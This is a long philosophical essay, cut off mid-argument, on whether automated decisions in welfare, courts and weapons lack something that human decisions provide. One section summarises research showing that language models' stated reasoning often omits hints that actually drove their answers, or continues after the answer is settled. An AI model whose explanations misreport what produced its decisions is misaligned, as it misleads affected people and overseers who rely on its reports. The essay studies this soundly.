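# Whether it matters morally that a human being decides, and the proposed right to meaningful human contact

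## What it means for a person, and not a machine, to decide

Governments, courts, hospitals and employers now use computer systems to make decisions that people used to make, such as who gets bail, who gets a job interview and how many hours of help a disabled person has at home. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anything morally important is lost when a machine makes such a decision as well as a person would. Two proposed rights have grown out of this disagreement. The first is a right to a human decision, which means having a person decide one's case. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed such a right. The second, a right to meaningful human contact, dates from 2017 and is a right not to be left to machines where contact with other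 people matters, above all in care.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a state programme that paid for a carer to visit her. She uses a wheelchair, her hands have stiffened, and she needs help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and wash. A nurse allotted her 56 hours of visits a week, the most the programme allowed. Colin Lecher (2018) reported in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that an assessor later typed notes into a computer and told Dobbs she would now get 32. Dobbs pleaded with her, but by Dobbs' account neither of them quite understood what was happening. The Markup (2020) explains that until 2016 a nurse visited each applicant and decided the hours, and that afterwards an algorithm calculated them from survey answers. A lawsuit later revealed a mistake by the vendor that installed the tool.

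The mistake makes the story easy to judge. Suppose instead that the algorithm had applied the programme's rules correctly, and that they gave someone in Dobbs' condition 32 hours. Would she still have a complaint, just because no person had decided?

### Decision, review and contact

Here, a human decision is one whose content a person settles by exercising judgment on the case, as when someone considers Dobbs' condition and concludes that she should have a certain number of hours. An automated decision is one whose content a computer system settles, with no person exercising judgment on the case. Human review is the re-examination of an existing decision by a person who has the power to change it. Human contact means only that the affected person (the one the decision is about) deals with a human being at some point in the process, whatever powers that human being has.

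The words "on the case" matter because people also make judgments when they design an automated system. Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people choose the training data, set the cut-offs and decide which kinds of error to tolerate. Whoever wrote the Arkansas formula exercised plenty of judgment, but did not apply it to Tammy Dobbs's particular case.

Dobbs had contact without a human decision. The assessor heard her plead but could only pass on the algorithm's number, and a kinder assessor would have had to pass on the same one. If an official instead read Dobbs' file, thought hard about it, settled on 40 hours and posted her a letter, a person would have decided without meeting her. Review can also happen without contact or a human initial decision, as when the algorithm sets the hours and an appeals officer who never meets Dobbs reads the papers and restores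 the figure to 56. The nurse's visit under the old system gave Dobbs both contact and a human decision, and would have done so even if the programme had allowed no appeals.

Some of what is called review lets people talk to a human being but does not reconsider their case. Around 2011, Idaho introduced its own formula for home care funding, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42 percent. Richard Eppink of the civil liberties group ACLU, who fought the formula in court, told Lecher that the people hearing appeals could not understand it either, and would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

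People can also lose human contact without any change in who decides their cases. In RecentlyHeard's *Social Security Unraveling* (2026), three social work professors describe how the US Social Security Administration closed six of its ten regional offices, moved more services online and put more AI on its phone lines. Those changes alone do not determine who rules on a disability claim. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists three separate entitlements: freedom from solely automated decisions, review by a person, and the option of contact with a human being instead of a robot.

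Some systems combine human judgment with automated decisions. Nebraska adopted an assessment tool called interRAI for disability services in 2025, and Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* follows several families whose funding fell as a result. Assessors interview people and score their answers, the state calculates an index from the scores, and the index determines the funding tier. Doug Straub, who cannot speak or walk, scored 1.06, in the middle of the intermediate tier, which runs from 0.76 to 1.23. Another man, Will Safranek, scored 1.23, a hundredth short of the high tier. His father listed 49 issues and errors, and the state corrected several answers, but the index did not change. Although a person was present at every stage and human judgment went into the answers, the index set the tier, which makes this much closer to an automated decision than to a human one.

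Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the dispute is really about when humans take part, since they nearly always do at some point.

This worry is older than AI, since people have long complained about officials who apply the rule and look no further. Suppose the assessor had worked out Dobbs' hours by hand, from a printed table she had no power to depart from. The federal government required something close to this. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, when Arkansas officials asked whether they could award hours without the algorithm, a federal Medicaid official answered that the state could not allow nurses to use discretion. A nurse under that instruction makes no decision in the sense defined above, and neither does any computer. Arkansas defended rigid rules on the familiar ground that the old system was ripe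 for favouritism and arbitrary decisions, while recipients replied that there was no evidence of such bias. Anyone who objects to the algorithm because nobody weighed Dobbs' circumstances has to object equally to the nurse with the table, so an objection to machines as such needs a further reason.

### Better decisions, or human ones

Much of the case for human deciders is that they decide better, because they notice what a form leaves out and catch errors. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. This is an argument about accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct by the standard they are meant to apply, and it favors machines where they are more accurate.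 In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer.

Other arguments hold that a human decision matters even when it is no better than a machine's. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas distinguishes questions of "functionality" from questions of "inherent significance". He gives the example of a person who has been out of work for months or years and whose applications are always rejected by automated systems, without a human being ever reading one. Even if the software is as good as the average recruiter, something still seems wrong to Tasioulas, though he admits that it is hard to pin down and that the worry may be only nostalgia. Susienka is more confident. She argues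 that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, whether or not the system consistently reaches the conclusions that human experts would reach.

People tend not to distinguish these when they complain. "A person would have listened to her" may mean that a listener would have learned something about Dobbs that the survey missed, and so got the hours right. That complaint would no longer apply if the machine had the same information. But the sentence may also mean that the state owed Dobbs a listener regardless of the result, and better information would not resolve that complaint.

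### The matched cases

*Against Moral Deference* (2026) quotes the philosophers Eisikovits and Feldman, who ask whether any discomfort would remain if AI decisions became fairer than typical human ones. Two hypothetical cases make their question more concrete. Two women in the same condition apply for home care, and each gets 32 hours and an identically worded letter giving the reasons. An official studied the first woman's file and wrote her letter, while a machine set the second woman's hours and wrote hers. Does the second woman have a complaint that the first lacks?

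The pair was a little far-fetched when the machines were risk scores, because a score is a number without an explanation. A language model in 2026 can write the letter and also take the woman's call when she rings to protest.

If she does have a complaint, it must be about how the decision came about, or who or what made it, because the hours and the explanation are identical. The test can establish only this much, not how serious the complaint is. In real choices between officials and machines, the outcomes are also seldom equal.

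The test can also mislead, because people find it hard to believe that the two cases are the same. Someone who feels that the machine has wronged the woman may be assuming, without noticing, that it would get the next case wrong, or that nobody at the agency would answer for the letter. A fair use of the test rules out such assumptions one at a time, for example by stipulating that the machine and the official are equally accurate over thousands of cases, or that the complaints office is equally responsive in both cases. The match also covers only the written reasons, and the official may have had a hunch and written the letter afterwards.

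Finding no moral difference between a matched pair of human and machine decisions does not settle the question either, because some of what people value in human decisions does not show up in a single pair. Susienka also argues that outsourcing decisions wears down citizens' sense of responsibility for their own society, an effect that a single letter cannot have. Tasioulas sees value in a judge's freedom to choose a merciful sentence from a range of justified ones. A matched pair fixes the sentence in advance, so it leaves out the variation that would show this freedom.

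### From a reason to a right

The matched cases are meant to isolate process value, which lies in how someone reaches a decision, apart from whether the outcome is correct. A court that convicts a guilty man without hearing him reaches the right verdict, but most people would say that it has wronged him. But a process value need not be one that only human beings can supply. Treating like cases alike is a virtue of procedure, and machines are rather good at it. An abstract on the website Private Law Theory argues that automated systems sometimes violate "duties of consideration" towards the people they affect, starting from the problem that some systems are opaque. A transparent machine might satisfy a duty of that kind. Anyone arguing for human deciders therefore has to identify something valuable in the process and show that no machine could provide it.

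An argument that manages both gives a pro tanto reason for a human decision, meaning a reason that always counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is such a reason, because it still counts even when a medical emergency outweighs it. Where a reason for human deciders applies, and how strongly, is a separate question. Tasioulas thinks that the human factor may have little or no weight in diagnosing cancer, where only accuracy matters, but enough weight in criminal sentencing to justify somewhat less sound sentences overall. The human factor can also favor a machine, since an elderly person who needs help with bathing may find a robot less embarrassing.

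A right to a human decision is stronger than a reason to provide one. If Arkansas merely has a reason to let a person settle Dobbs' hours, it may weigh that reason honestly against the cost of nurses and still use the algorithm. Dobbs may regret the outcome, but nobody has wronged her. If she has a right, the state owes her a human decision, ordinary savings do not excuse it from providing one, and she in particular has a grievance if it fails to. Establishing the right therefore requires showing that her interest is weighty enough to put the state under a duty, and that the state owes this duty to her and not just to the public. It also requires specifying which decisions the right covers. In 2020 Huq found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely, justified it clearly or marked out its scope.

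*The right to human decision* sets out three main forms such a right can take: contesting a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opting out of the machine in favour of a human decision-maker, and excluding machines altogether from certain kinds of decision.

Under a right to review, the algorithm would still give Dobbs 32 hours, but she could appeal to someone with the power to change that. The human reviewer comes in late, and usually only if the affected person acts. In Nebraska, Doug Straub's father had ten days to appeal if he wanted to keep his son's old funding in the meantime. By the end of January 2026, 238 families had appealed, and the state had closed 107 of the cases without reversing any determination. It affirmed 61, and the other 46 were withdrawn or dismissed, some after the state had adjusted the assessment. Even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged,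 as Tech Policy Press notes, so the next person has to appeal as well. Review can also happen without a complaint, as under a bill Nebraska's legislature passed in April 2026 that requires a supervisor to look at every assessment that lowers someone's tier.

With a right to opt out, Dobbs could ask for a nurse before any algorithm ran, and a person would decide from the start. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, appears on its face to grant this kind of right. For Dobbs to use such a right, the state would have to keep employing nurses who can exercise discretion, and she would have to know that an algorithm was involved, which at the time she did not.

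A ban on automated decisions takes the choice away from the person affected. A defendant who believes the judge is prejudiced, for example, cannot choose a machine instead. France adopted such a ban in 1978, decades before courts and welfare offices used machine learning. Its law on data files forbade judges and administrators to base an assessment of someone's conduct on automatic processing that described that person's profile or personality.

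The choice of form depends on what makes a human decision valuable. If the state owes Dobbs a human decision, she should normally be free to waive it, and an opt-out lets her do so. A ban makes more sense if the value is not hers alone to give up, as with Susienka's concern for citizens' responsibility for their society. Review best addresses the worry about mistakes. But the matched cases contain no mistake, so anyone who thinks review would satisfy the woman with the machine's letter has to explain what she gains when a person later confirms a correct result.

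## Weighing reasons, and whether it matters how a decision is reached

One answer is that the first woman gains a decision-maker who understood the reasons in the letter and acted on them. The official who set her hours read her file and the programme's rules and concluded from them that 32 was right. The machine produced the same number and the same sentences in some other way. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that how a decision is reached matters in itself. He writes about appeal judges, but most of his argument also holds for anyone who applies public rules to a particular person.

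Tasioulas argues on terms that ought to favor machines. He sets aside the common complaints that a machine judge cannot show mercy or depart from a rule that would cause injustice. He also takes a "thin" view of the rule of law, which includes only formal requirements on how law operates and leaves out human rights and democracy. The legal theorist Lon Fuller listed eight such requirements: laws must be general, announced in advance, not retroactive, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must follow the laws as announced. Fuller called the last one congruence, and machines ought to be good at it, since they don't get tired or take bribes.

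Tasioulas thinks that something still goes missing. His argument comes down to five premises.

1. People have reasons to want a good outcome, and further reasons to want it to come about in one way and not another. Tasioulas calls these first-order and second-order reasons. Someone choosing a spouse has reason to choose well, but also reason to do the choosing, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better.
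2. The rule of law is valuable mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, which is their capacity to step back from habit and desire, weigh the reasons for and against doing something, and act on the result. People can build the law into their plans only if it is public, clear and stable, and only if officials then apply it as announced.
3. Officials fully respect that capacity only when they reach a decision because the law supports it, and can justify it to the affected person in those terms.
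4. Only a decision-maker with rational autonomy can do this, because it means treating the law as a reason and committing oneself to it.
5. Machines do not have rational autonomy. However cleverly a machine pursues a goal, it cannot ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

Anyone who accepts all five has to conclude that the woman with the machine's letter lacks something the rule of law ought to give her, even though her hours are correct. Tasioulas names three losses: a proper explanation, an official who answers for the decision, and a relationship in which the same law guides both the person deciding and the person affected. Only the first depends on how a decision-maker handles reasons.

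### Complying with a rule and conforming to it

A person complies with a rule by taking it into account and being guided by it. Conduct conforms to a rule when it fits the rule, whatever the cause. A driver who sees the sign and slows to 30 complies with the speed limit, while a driver whose van cannot go faster than 30 merely conforms to it and may never have noticed the sign. Tasioulas holds that officials owe people compliance, not just conformity.

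The idea is old. In the *Laws*, Plato contrasts doctors who treat slaves with doctors who treat free citizens. A slave's doctor works by trial and error, prescribes something and hurries off to the next patient. A free citizen's doctor studies where diseases come from, talks with the patient and the patient's friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The slave may well get the right medicine. Tasioulas likens the slave doctor's trial and error to a machine-learning system trained on a vast amount of data.

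He sees several ways an automated decision can leave people without the explanation they need. There may be no explanation, because a company keeps its algorithm secret or even its engineers cannot work out why the system does what it does. The explanation may be one that only engineers can follow. Or it may account for the output without justifying it. For example, a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs turned out to rely on the snow in the picture. The program Lex Machina apparently predicts the results of US patent suits better than patent lawyers do, using details such as the names of the judges and law firms. A party who learned that the name of their law firm had counted against them would know why they lost but have no reason to accept the result.

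Language models avoid many of these problems because they can write a clear legal justification in seconds. But a justification can be sound and readable even if it played no part in producing the decision, and Tasioulas regards such a justification as a kind of fool's gold.

### Judging the output

Volokh (2019), a law professor at UCLA, thinks that none of this should count against a machine. In *Chief Justice Robots*, he proposes a competition in which a computer and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts grades the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. If the computer's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average judge's, he thinks it is good enough to be a judge. He compares the machine with average judges because it would replace them, not the best ones.

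Volokh imagines two designs. Engineers program Judge Hal with the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which hardly looks like following rules. Volokh says that if the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Robby is the better judge. He likewise treats oaths and personal integrity as means to fair and sound results. Perhaps a machine cannot be wise, but he thinks the wisdom of the judgment matters more to litigants than the wisdom of the judge.

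Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of courts, recommends "outcome-thinking", which means asking what benefits judges bring and whether a machine could deliver them by its own methods. He thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines can only do human work by copying how humans do it. Tasioulas discusses Susskind's approach alongside Volokh's test.

The output view has a good answer to the premise about planning. Tammy Dobbs can arrange her life around the programme's rules as long as decisions reliably match them, and an automated system might even make planning easier. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 whose legislators write the laws and whose state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them to decide cases. The model can also issue advisory opinions, so anyone unsure whether a plan is lawful could ask it in advance,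 which is more help with planning than most human courts give.

Tasioulas replies that understanding the reasons that move officials gives us a better kind of predictability than noticing a pattern in their behaviour. He also wants assurance that a lawful decision is no coincidence. There is no such assurance with the wolf detector, which relies on snow and will fail when someone photographs a husky in winter. But this worry is about future cases, and a fair version of the matched cases stipulates equal accuracy. That leaves a narrower claim, that applying the law to someone because it is the law is in itself a way of respecting them.

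The example of the spouse does little to support that claim. It shows that people can have good reason to make their own choices, and so that a process can matter apart from its result. But neither of the two women makes the choice, since someone or something else sets the hours in both cases. The example therefore leaves open whether an official's understanding of the reasons also matters apart from the result.

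Volokh's test has its own weakness, because its standard is persuasion. His AI judge would choose the result it could defend most persuasively. A system designed to persuade experts may get better at it whether or not it is right. The same is true of human advocates, but a court normally hears one on each side and has a judge who is not trying to win. Volokh grants that his panel would have biases, but answers that we also have to choose human judges without any objective measure. He proposes a different test for findings of fact, where persuasiveness is a poorer guide.

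People also act on conclusions whose grounds they have not examined. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira gives the example of a child who avoids a burn by staying away from the stove because a parent said so, without understanding the danger. He calls this mere conformity and thinks it is often valuable, because it lets people benefit from thinking they could not do themselves. Courts sometimes do the same. The legal scholar Yoav Dotan uses the term "avoidance deference" for cases in which one court adopts another's conclusion and deliberately does not examine its reasoning. This is a fair defence of an official who relies on a system she doesn't understand, provided that the system works, which Ferreira takes as given. It is less useful as an answer to the claimant, because Ferreira is defending people who follow guidance, not the people to whom they apply it.

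### Whether a machine can make a moral judgment

The fullest debate over the premise that machines lack the right capacities has been about weapons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser hold that even a weapon that decided as well as a human soldier would be objectionable. One of their reasons, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions summarises it in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that nobody can reduce human moral judgment to a complete list of principles. Robots follow step-by-step instructions, so a robot could replicate moral judgment only if someone could write such a list.

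That reasoning fits Judge Hal but fits language models badly, because nobody writes out the principles they apply. They learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it by people arguing about hard cases, so a model might come to match human judgments that no one could write down as rules. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, still maintain that people respond to situations in ways machines cannot. If those abilities could be codified, they argue, engineers would probably have coded them into the machines already. They add that no one could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on whether to kill somebody. This is persuasive about a system that only picks out enemy fighters, but less so about a model that reads an entire case file in plain language, including the parts nobody expected to matter.

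The other ground is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. On the accounts the three philosophers rely on, taking something as a reason requires attitudes such as belief, which they think machines lack. To show that motives matter, they imagine a racist soldier in a just war who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. Most people would think it wrong to send him. A machine hates nobody, so the closer comparison is with a soldier who feels nothing at all, and there it is harder to tell whether people object to his motives or just don't trust him. A short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, concludes that the argument is unsound.

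Purves, Jenkins and Strawser regard the objection as a pro tanto reason, which a machine's better record could outweigh. They also accept the awkward consequence that it applies to an intelligent landmine that can tell a soldier from a child, but not to an ordinary landmine that kills whoever steps on it, because only the intelligent one chooses its victims. If the same holds for home care, the objection would be stronger against a language model that considers Dobbs' circumstances than against a printed table. People who object to automated benefits usually object more to the table.

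Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that the defect lies in the nature of AI. Even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, whereas a valid judicial decision has to rest on rationales. But it is hard to show that correlations can never add up to sensitivity to reasons. A description of neurons firing in a judge's brain doesn't mention rationales either, a similarity Volokh emphasizes.

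Tasioulas's version rests on the machine's inability to commit itself, not on how it computes. He argues that a machine cannot stand back and decide whether to bind itself to a legal system. He limits the claim to AI as currently known and to the kind of general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects. The chapter grew out of a lecture in October 2021, before chatbots were in wide public use. A language model in 2026 will write a case for and against its own instructions if asked. That falls short of commitment, but there is no agreed test for what would count. So the premise rests on a view about what agents are, and better performance alone would neither confirm nor refute it.

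### Being judged as an individual

People who lose out to an algorithm often say that it treated them as a statistic. Aristotle, the usual source for the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, also held that general terms cannot capture everything about human conduct. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the resulting ideal "individualised" justice, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. The US Supreme Court appealed to a similar ideal in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), when it spoke of respect for each person's unique personality. A predictive model seems bound to violate this ideal, because it gives two people with the same recorded features the same result, based on what happened to earlier people with those features.

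But human judges also generalise. Volokh points out that we distrust a witness who is a close friend of one of the parties because experience tells us friends are often biased. A nurse who has done the job for twenty years decides how much help Dobbs needs partly by remembering other people whose hands had stiffened. If it is wrong to judge one person in the light of others, the nurse is as much at fault as the algorithm, and it is hard to see how anybody could judge well without drawing on other cases.

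It makes better sense to demand only that whoever decides be open to facts about the person that nobody thought to ask about. The Arkansas algorithm that set Dobbs' hours fails this test because it worked from survey answers, so a fact the survey didn't ask about could not affect the result. A nurse can take in such a fact, and so can a language model that reads letters and case notes. Humans have a real advantage over a score here, but not obviously over language models. Whether a model gives the unexpected fact its proper weight is a question about accuracy.

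Someone who complains of being treated as a statistic may also mean that the decision-maker answered the wrong question. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend algorithms as a cure for inconsistent judgments. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises them for treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. That leaves out how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. A man jailed because people like him tend to abscond can complain that nobody has asked whether he ought to be in jail. He could make the same complaint about a human magistrate who only made a forecast.

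### Explaining a decision and weighing someone's reasons

Having one's reasons weighed is different from getting an explanation, and either can happen without the other. A jury may argue over the evidence for a week and then announce a verdict without explaining it. It has also become easy to produce an explanation without weighing the person's reasons. Nevada planned to use a Google tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, hoping to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, observes that claimants could then receive full written reasons even though no responsible official had done the thinking those reasons describe.

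Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, finds a stricter standard in Australia. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about land that First Nations women held sacred, a government minister with a statutory duty to consider people's representations relied on a summary. The judges said he had to consider the documents himself, and that a summary gave him only someone else's view of them. In similar cases, American courts ask whether the agency has given a satisfactory explanation. Pasquale does not think a minister must read every page, and mentions a case with over 700 pages of submissions, but he would require the minister to personally consider the arguments that might decide the matter.

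The Australian rule shows that a duty to consider goes beyond a duty to explain. It requires that the official responsible for the decision do the considering. The rule is not specific to machines, since the minister fell short by relying on a summary that people had written for him.

Most of the recent debate has been about explanation. European law offers some support for a right to explanation. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, published by Tech Policy Press, lists it among the elements of procedural fairness that the GDPR and the EU's AI Act are meant to protect. Philosophers usually ground the right in informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand decisions that affect you, argue your side and adjust what you do. Dobbs, for example, could not dispute a number because she did not know where it came from.

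Cordasco and Véliz argued in 2026 that this interest cannot support a general right. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it describes the decision truthfully, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. They claim that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the criteria have to be discovered along the way. An employer choosing the first head of a new research group might be an example. The employer may learn what the job needs only by meeting the candidates, and a duty to give checkable grounds would push the choice towards degrees and years of experience, even if a worse candidate had more of both. The conflict arises for human decision-makers, and a similar one arises in AI systems.

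Their argument does not apply to every decision. A home care programme fixes its criteria in advance, so fully explaining Dobbs' hours need not make them less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that organisations sometimes owe full explanations for other reasons (legality, fairness and trust). Legality looks like a clear reason to give such explanations for a public benefit with published rules.

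According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025): 'No right to an explanation'* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg think a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unworkable or badly aimed. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* expresses doubt that anyone can extract the wanted explanations from automated systems, and recommends evaluating outcomes instead. By contrast, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends explanation both on procedural grounds and for its effects. It advises against uses of AI that leave people only checking outputs, but accepts opaque systems in supporting roles if someone can still explain the decision.

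None of this distinguishes the matched cases. Both women received the same letter, so if it satisfies one woman's right to an explanation, it satisfies the other's. The exception would be a right to be told the reasons that actually led to the decision.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers have tested language models on almost exactly this point. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common experiment, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options, and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than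 20 percent of the time. In a benefits office, the hint might be a line in the file where the assessor guesses at 32 hours, and that guess could determine the decision even though the letter discussed only mobility.

Other experiments interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning out, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or swapped it for meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the answer did not depend on the reasoning. Accounts of the results conflict. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that larger models are especially likely to be unfaithful.

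*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites more encouraging findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. It cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning as well, which continues long after the model has settled on its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without a reasoning stage. If faithfulness depends on whether the model needs the reasoning, the stated reasons would deserve most trust in hard cases and least in routine ones, which make up most of a welfare office's work. Affected people would also normally see only the final letter, which can differ from the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies that divergence in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions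 with planted hints, so it is a rough guide to letters about home care.

Human judges might not do better. Volokh cites a 2015 study in which judges' emotional reactions to litigants often influenced their decisions in ways the legal rules did not allow. He thinks people often cannot say confidently why they reached a judgment, especially about whether to believe a witness, and then construct explanations they hope will persuade. He also has the impression that most judges decline to discuss their reasons for past decisions. So the official's letter may be as much a rationalisation as the machine's.

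A machine's reasons are easier to check in one respect. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes, in the input, the factor the model gave as decisive in its reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. Suppose the letter says that the woman gets 32 hours because she can get out of bed by herself. The agency can change that fact in her file, run the case again and see whether the hours go up. Nobody can do this with an official, who will remember the first decision. *Position* suggests using the same test as a training objective, to make models' reasoning more faithful.

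Tasioulas expects the objection that he has compared real machines with ideal judges. He answers that it is at least possible for human judges to decide for the right reasons and explain them honestly, so it is reasonable to place hope in human judging. He also thinks that people can interpret one another better than they can interpret an algorithm, because they share a nature. The point about hope has some force for a court system that will hear many cases over many years. It offers little to a claimant whose official had a hunch and wrote the letter afterwards, or whose referee spent five minutes on a draft and signed it. On Tasioulas's own account, the affected person should have a decision that someone reached because of the reasons, and having a human decide does not guarantee that.

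## Being heard, and asking for mercy

Tammy Dobbs pleaded with the assessor rather than trying to out-argue her, and the plea failed because the assessor could not change the number. Many people who want a human being to decide their case similarly want to put their side to someone who might be moved by it. This reason for wanting a human concerns what the affected person gets to do, whereas Tasioulas's point about rational autonomy concerned what goes on inside the decision-maker.

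A hearing can bring out facts missing from the file. Lawyers and philosophers have also held that the state can owe someone a hearing even when its decision is already correct and the hearing will not change it.

### Hearings that change nothing

Fuller (1978) argues in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that a court is defined by how litigants take part in it. They present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the court must attend to them. Someone judging cattle at an agricultural fair must also be impartial, but may ignore what the owners say. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument has done something very wrong, even if he reaches the correct verdict, while a voter who falls asleep during a political broadcast has not.

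Fuller derives the need for an impartial judge from the litigant's participation, rejecting the alternative of starting from the judge and working out what a judge must do. His derivation requires a decision-maker that arguments can influence and a decision that can stand up to reasoned criticism, but it does not require the judge to be human. On Fuller's account, then, a machine might be able to adjudicate, but only if it can respond to reasons.

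Fuller did not think hearings suited every problem. A woman named Timken left her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which should go where. Whichever museum gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne, so every allocation affects the others, and neither side can usefully argue for one painting at a time. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere. A home care programme with a fixed budget is a little like this, because an extra hour for Dobbs may mean an hour less for someone who is not at the hearing. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a related difficulty, that automated systems both rule on individuals and make rules, which American law handles through separate procedures. A programmer who decides how many hours of care to allot for stiff hands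 has in effect made a rule for the whole state, and a hearing about one woman's hours is a poor place to challenge it.

The American law professor Jerry Mashaw defended hearings on grounds of dignity. US courts decide how much procedure the constitution requires partly by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Mashaw called its reasoning the model of competence, in which procedures should keep down the cost of mistakes. By that measure, a hearing that changes nothing is a waste of money. Cass (1986), reviewing Mashaw's book *Due Process in the Administrative State*, explains that Mashaw thought accuracy mattered mainly because it supports the conditions people need for moral agency and self-respect. Decisions that people can understand and a chance to take part also support those conditions. In an article that Huq quotes, Mashaw wrote that people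 need to explain and justify what they have done, and that losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth.

Mashaw admitted that this does not yield firm rights. A claim to respect has to be weighed against other claims, and there is no obvious scale for doing so. His theory also gives less support to human deciders than one might expect. Its main message, in Cass's summary, is that the state must not subject anyone to another person's will, and general, impersonal rules are one safeguard against this. Mashaw asked for fairness in adjudication but for rational and efficient decisions in bureaucratic administration, and home care seems to belong to the latter. A defender of the Arkansas algorithm could say that a published formula, correctly applied, does not subject Dobbs to anyone's will.

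The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron looks at what people want when they demand the rule of law. In Pakistan they wanted independent judges, and advocates for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay wanted hearings. Fuller's eight requirements for law include neither, so Waldron's *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* adds ten procedural ones, which apply whenever a government imposes a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss. They include an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence and argue about what the law means, and reasons that respond to the person's arguments. He justifies them by saying that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". Someone can have such a view whether or not their argument succeeds. Of the ten, only the demand for a legally trained judicial officer plainly assumes a human being. Waldron also requires that officer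 to be independent of other government agencies, which would rule out an agency's own algorithm and would equally rule out a nurse the agency employs.

A hearing that leaves the result unchanged is not necessarily an empty show that respects nobody, as an objector might say, because a result can stay the same for two reasons. Suppose a woman argues that 32 hours is too few, and the official considers her argument, finds that it does not fit the programme's rules, and keeps the figure. Another woman's official nods along while the decision letter sits sealed in his drawer. Both women leave with 32 hours, but only the first official would have changed the figure if given a good enough reason.

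In the sense used here, a decision-maker hears someone when what that person says reaches the decision and would change it if it gave good enough reason to. People can feel heard when this hasn't happened, and they may not feel heard when it has. If an appeal panel reads a woman's letter in silence, restores her hours and sends a two-line notice, it has heard her, though she may never know it.

### What a plea asks for

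Whether a machine could hear a plea depends on what the plea asks for. People in distress seldom separate their requests, so a plea such as "Please, I can't manage on this" may contain several.

The simplest kind of appeal offers a new fact. Suppose the neighbour who used to help a woman into bed has moved away, and the survey used to set her care hours has no question about neighbours. A language model that reads her letter can take this into account and recalculate her hours, so this kind of appeal does not require a human being. Huq argues that some new facts should not change a human official's decision either, because the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does. He also doubts that the right people would appeal. An appeal open to Catherine Taylor, whom a background check wrongly flagged, is also open to people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, whose claims the system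 rightly refused, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. A model that takes pleas by telephone in any language might help people who cannot write a formal letter, but it would still have to distinguish true stories from false ones.

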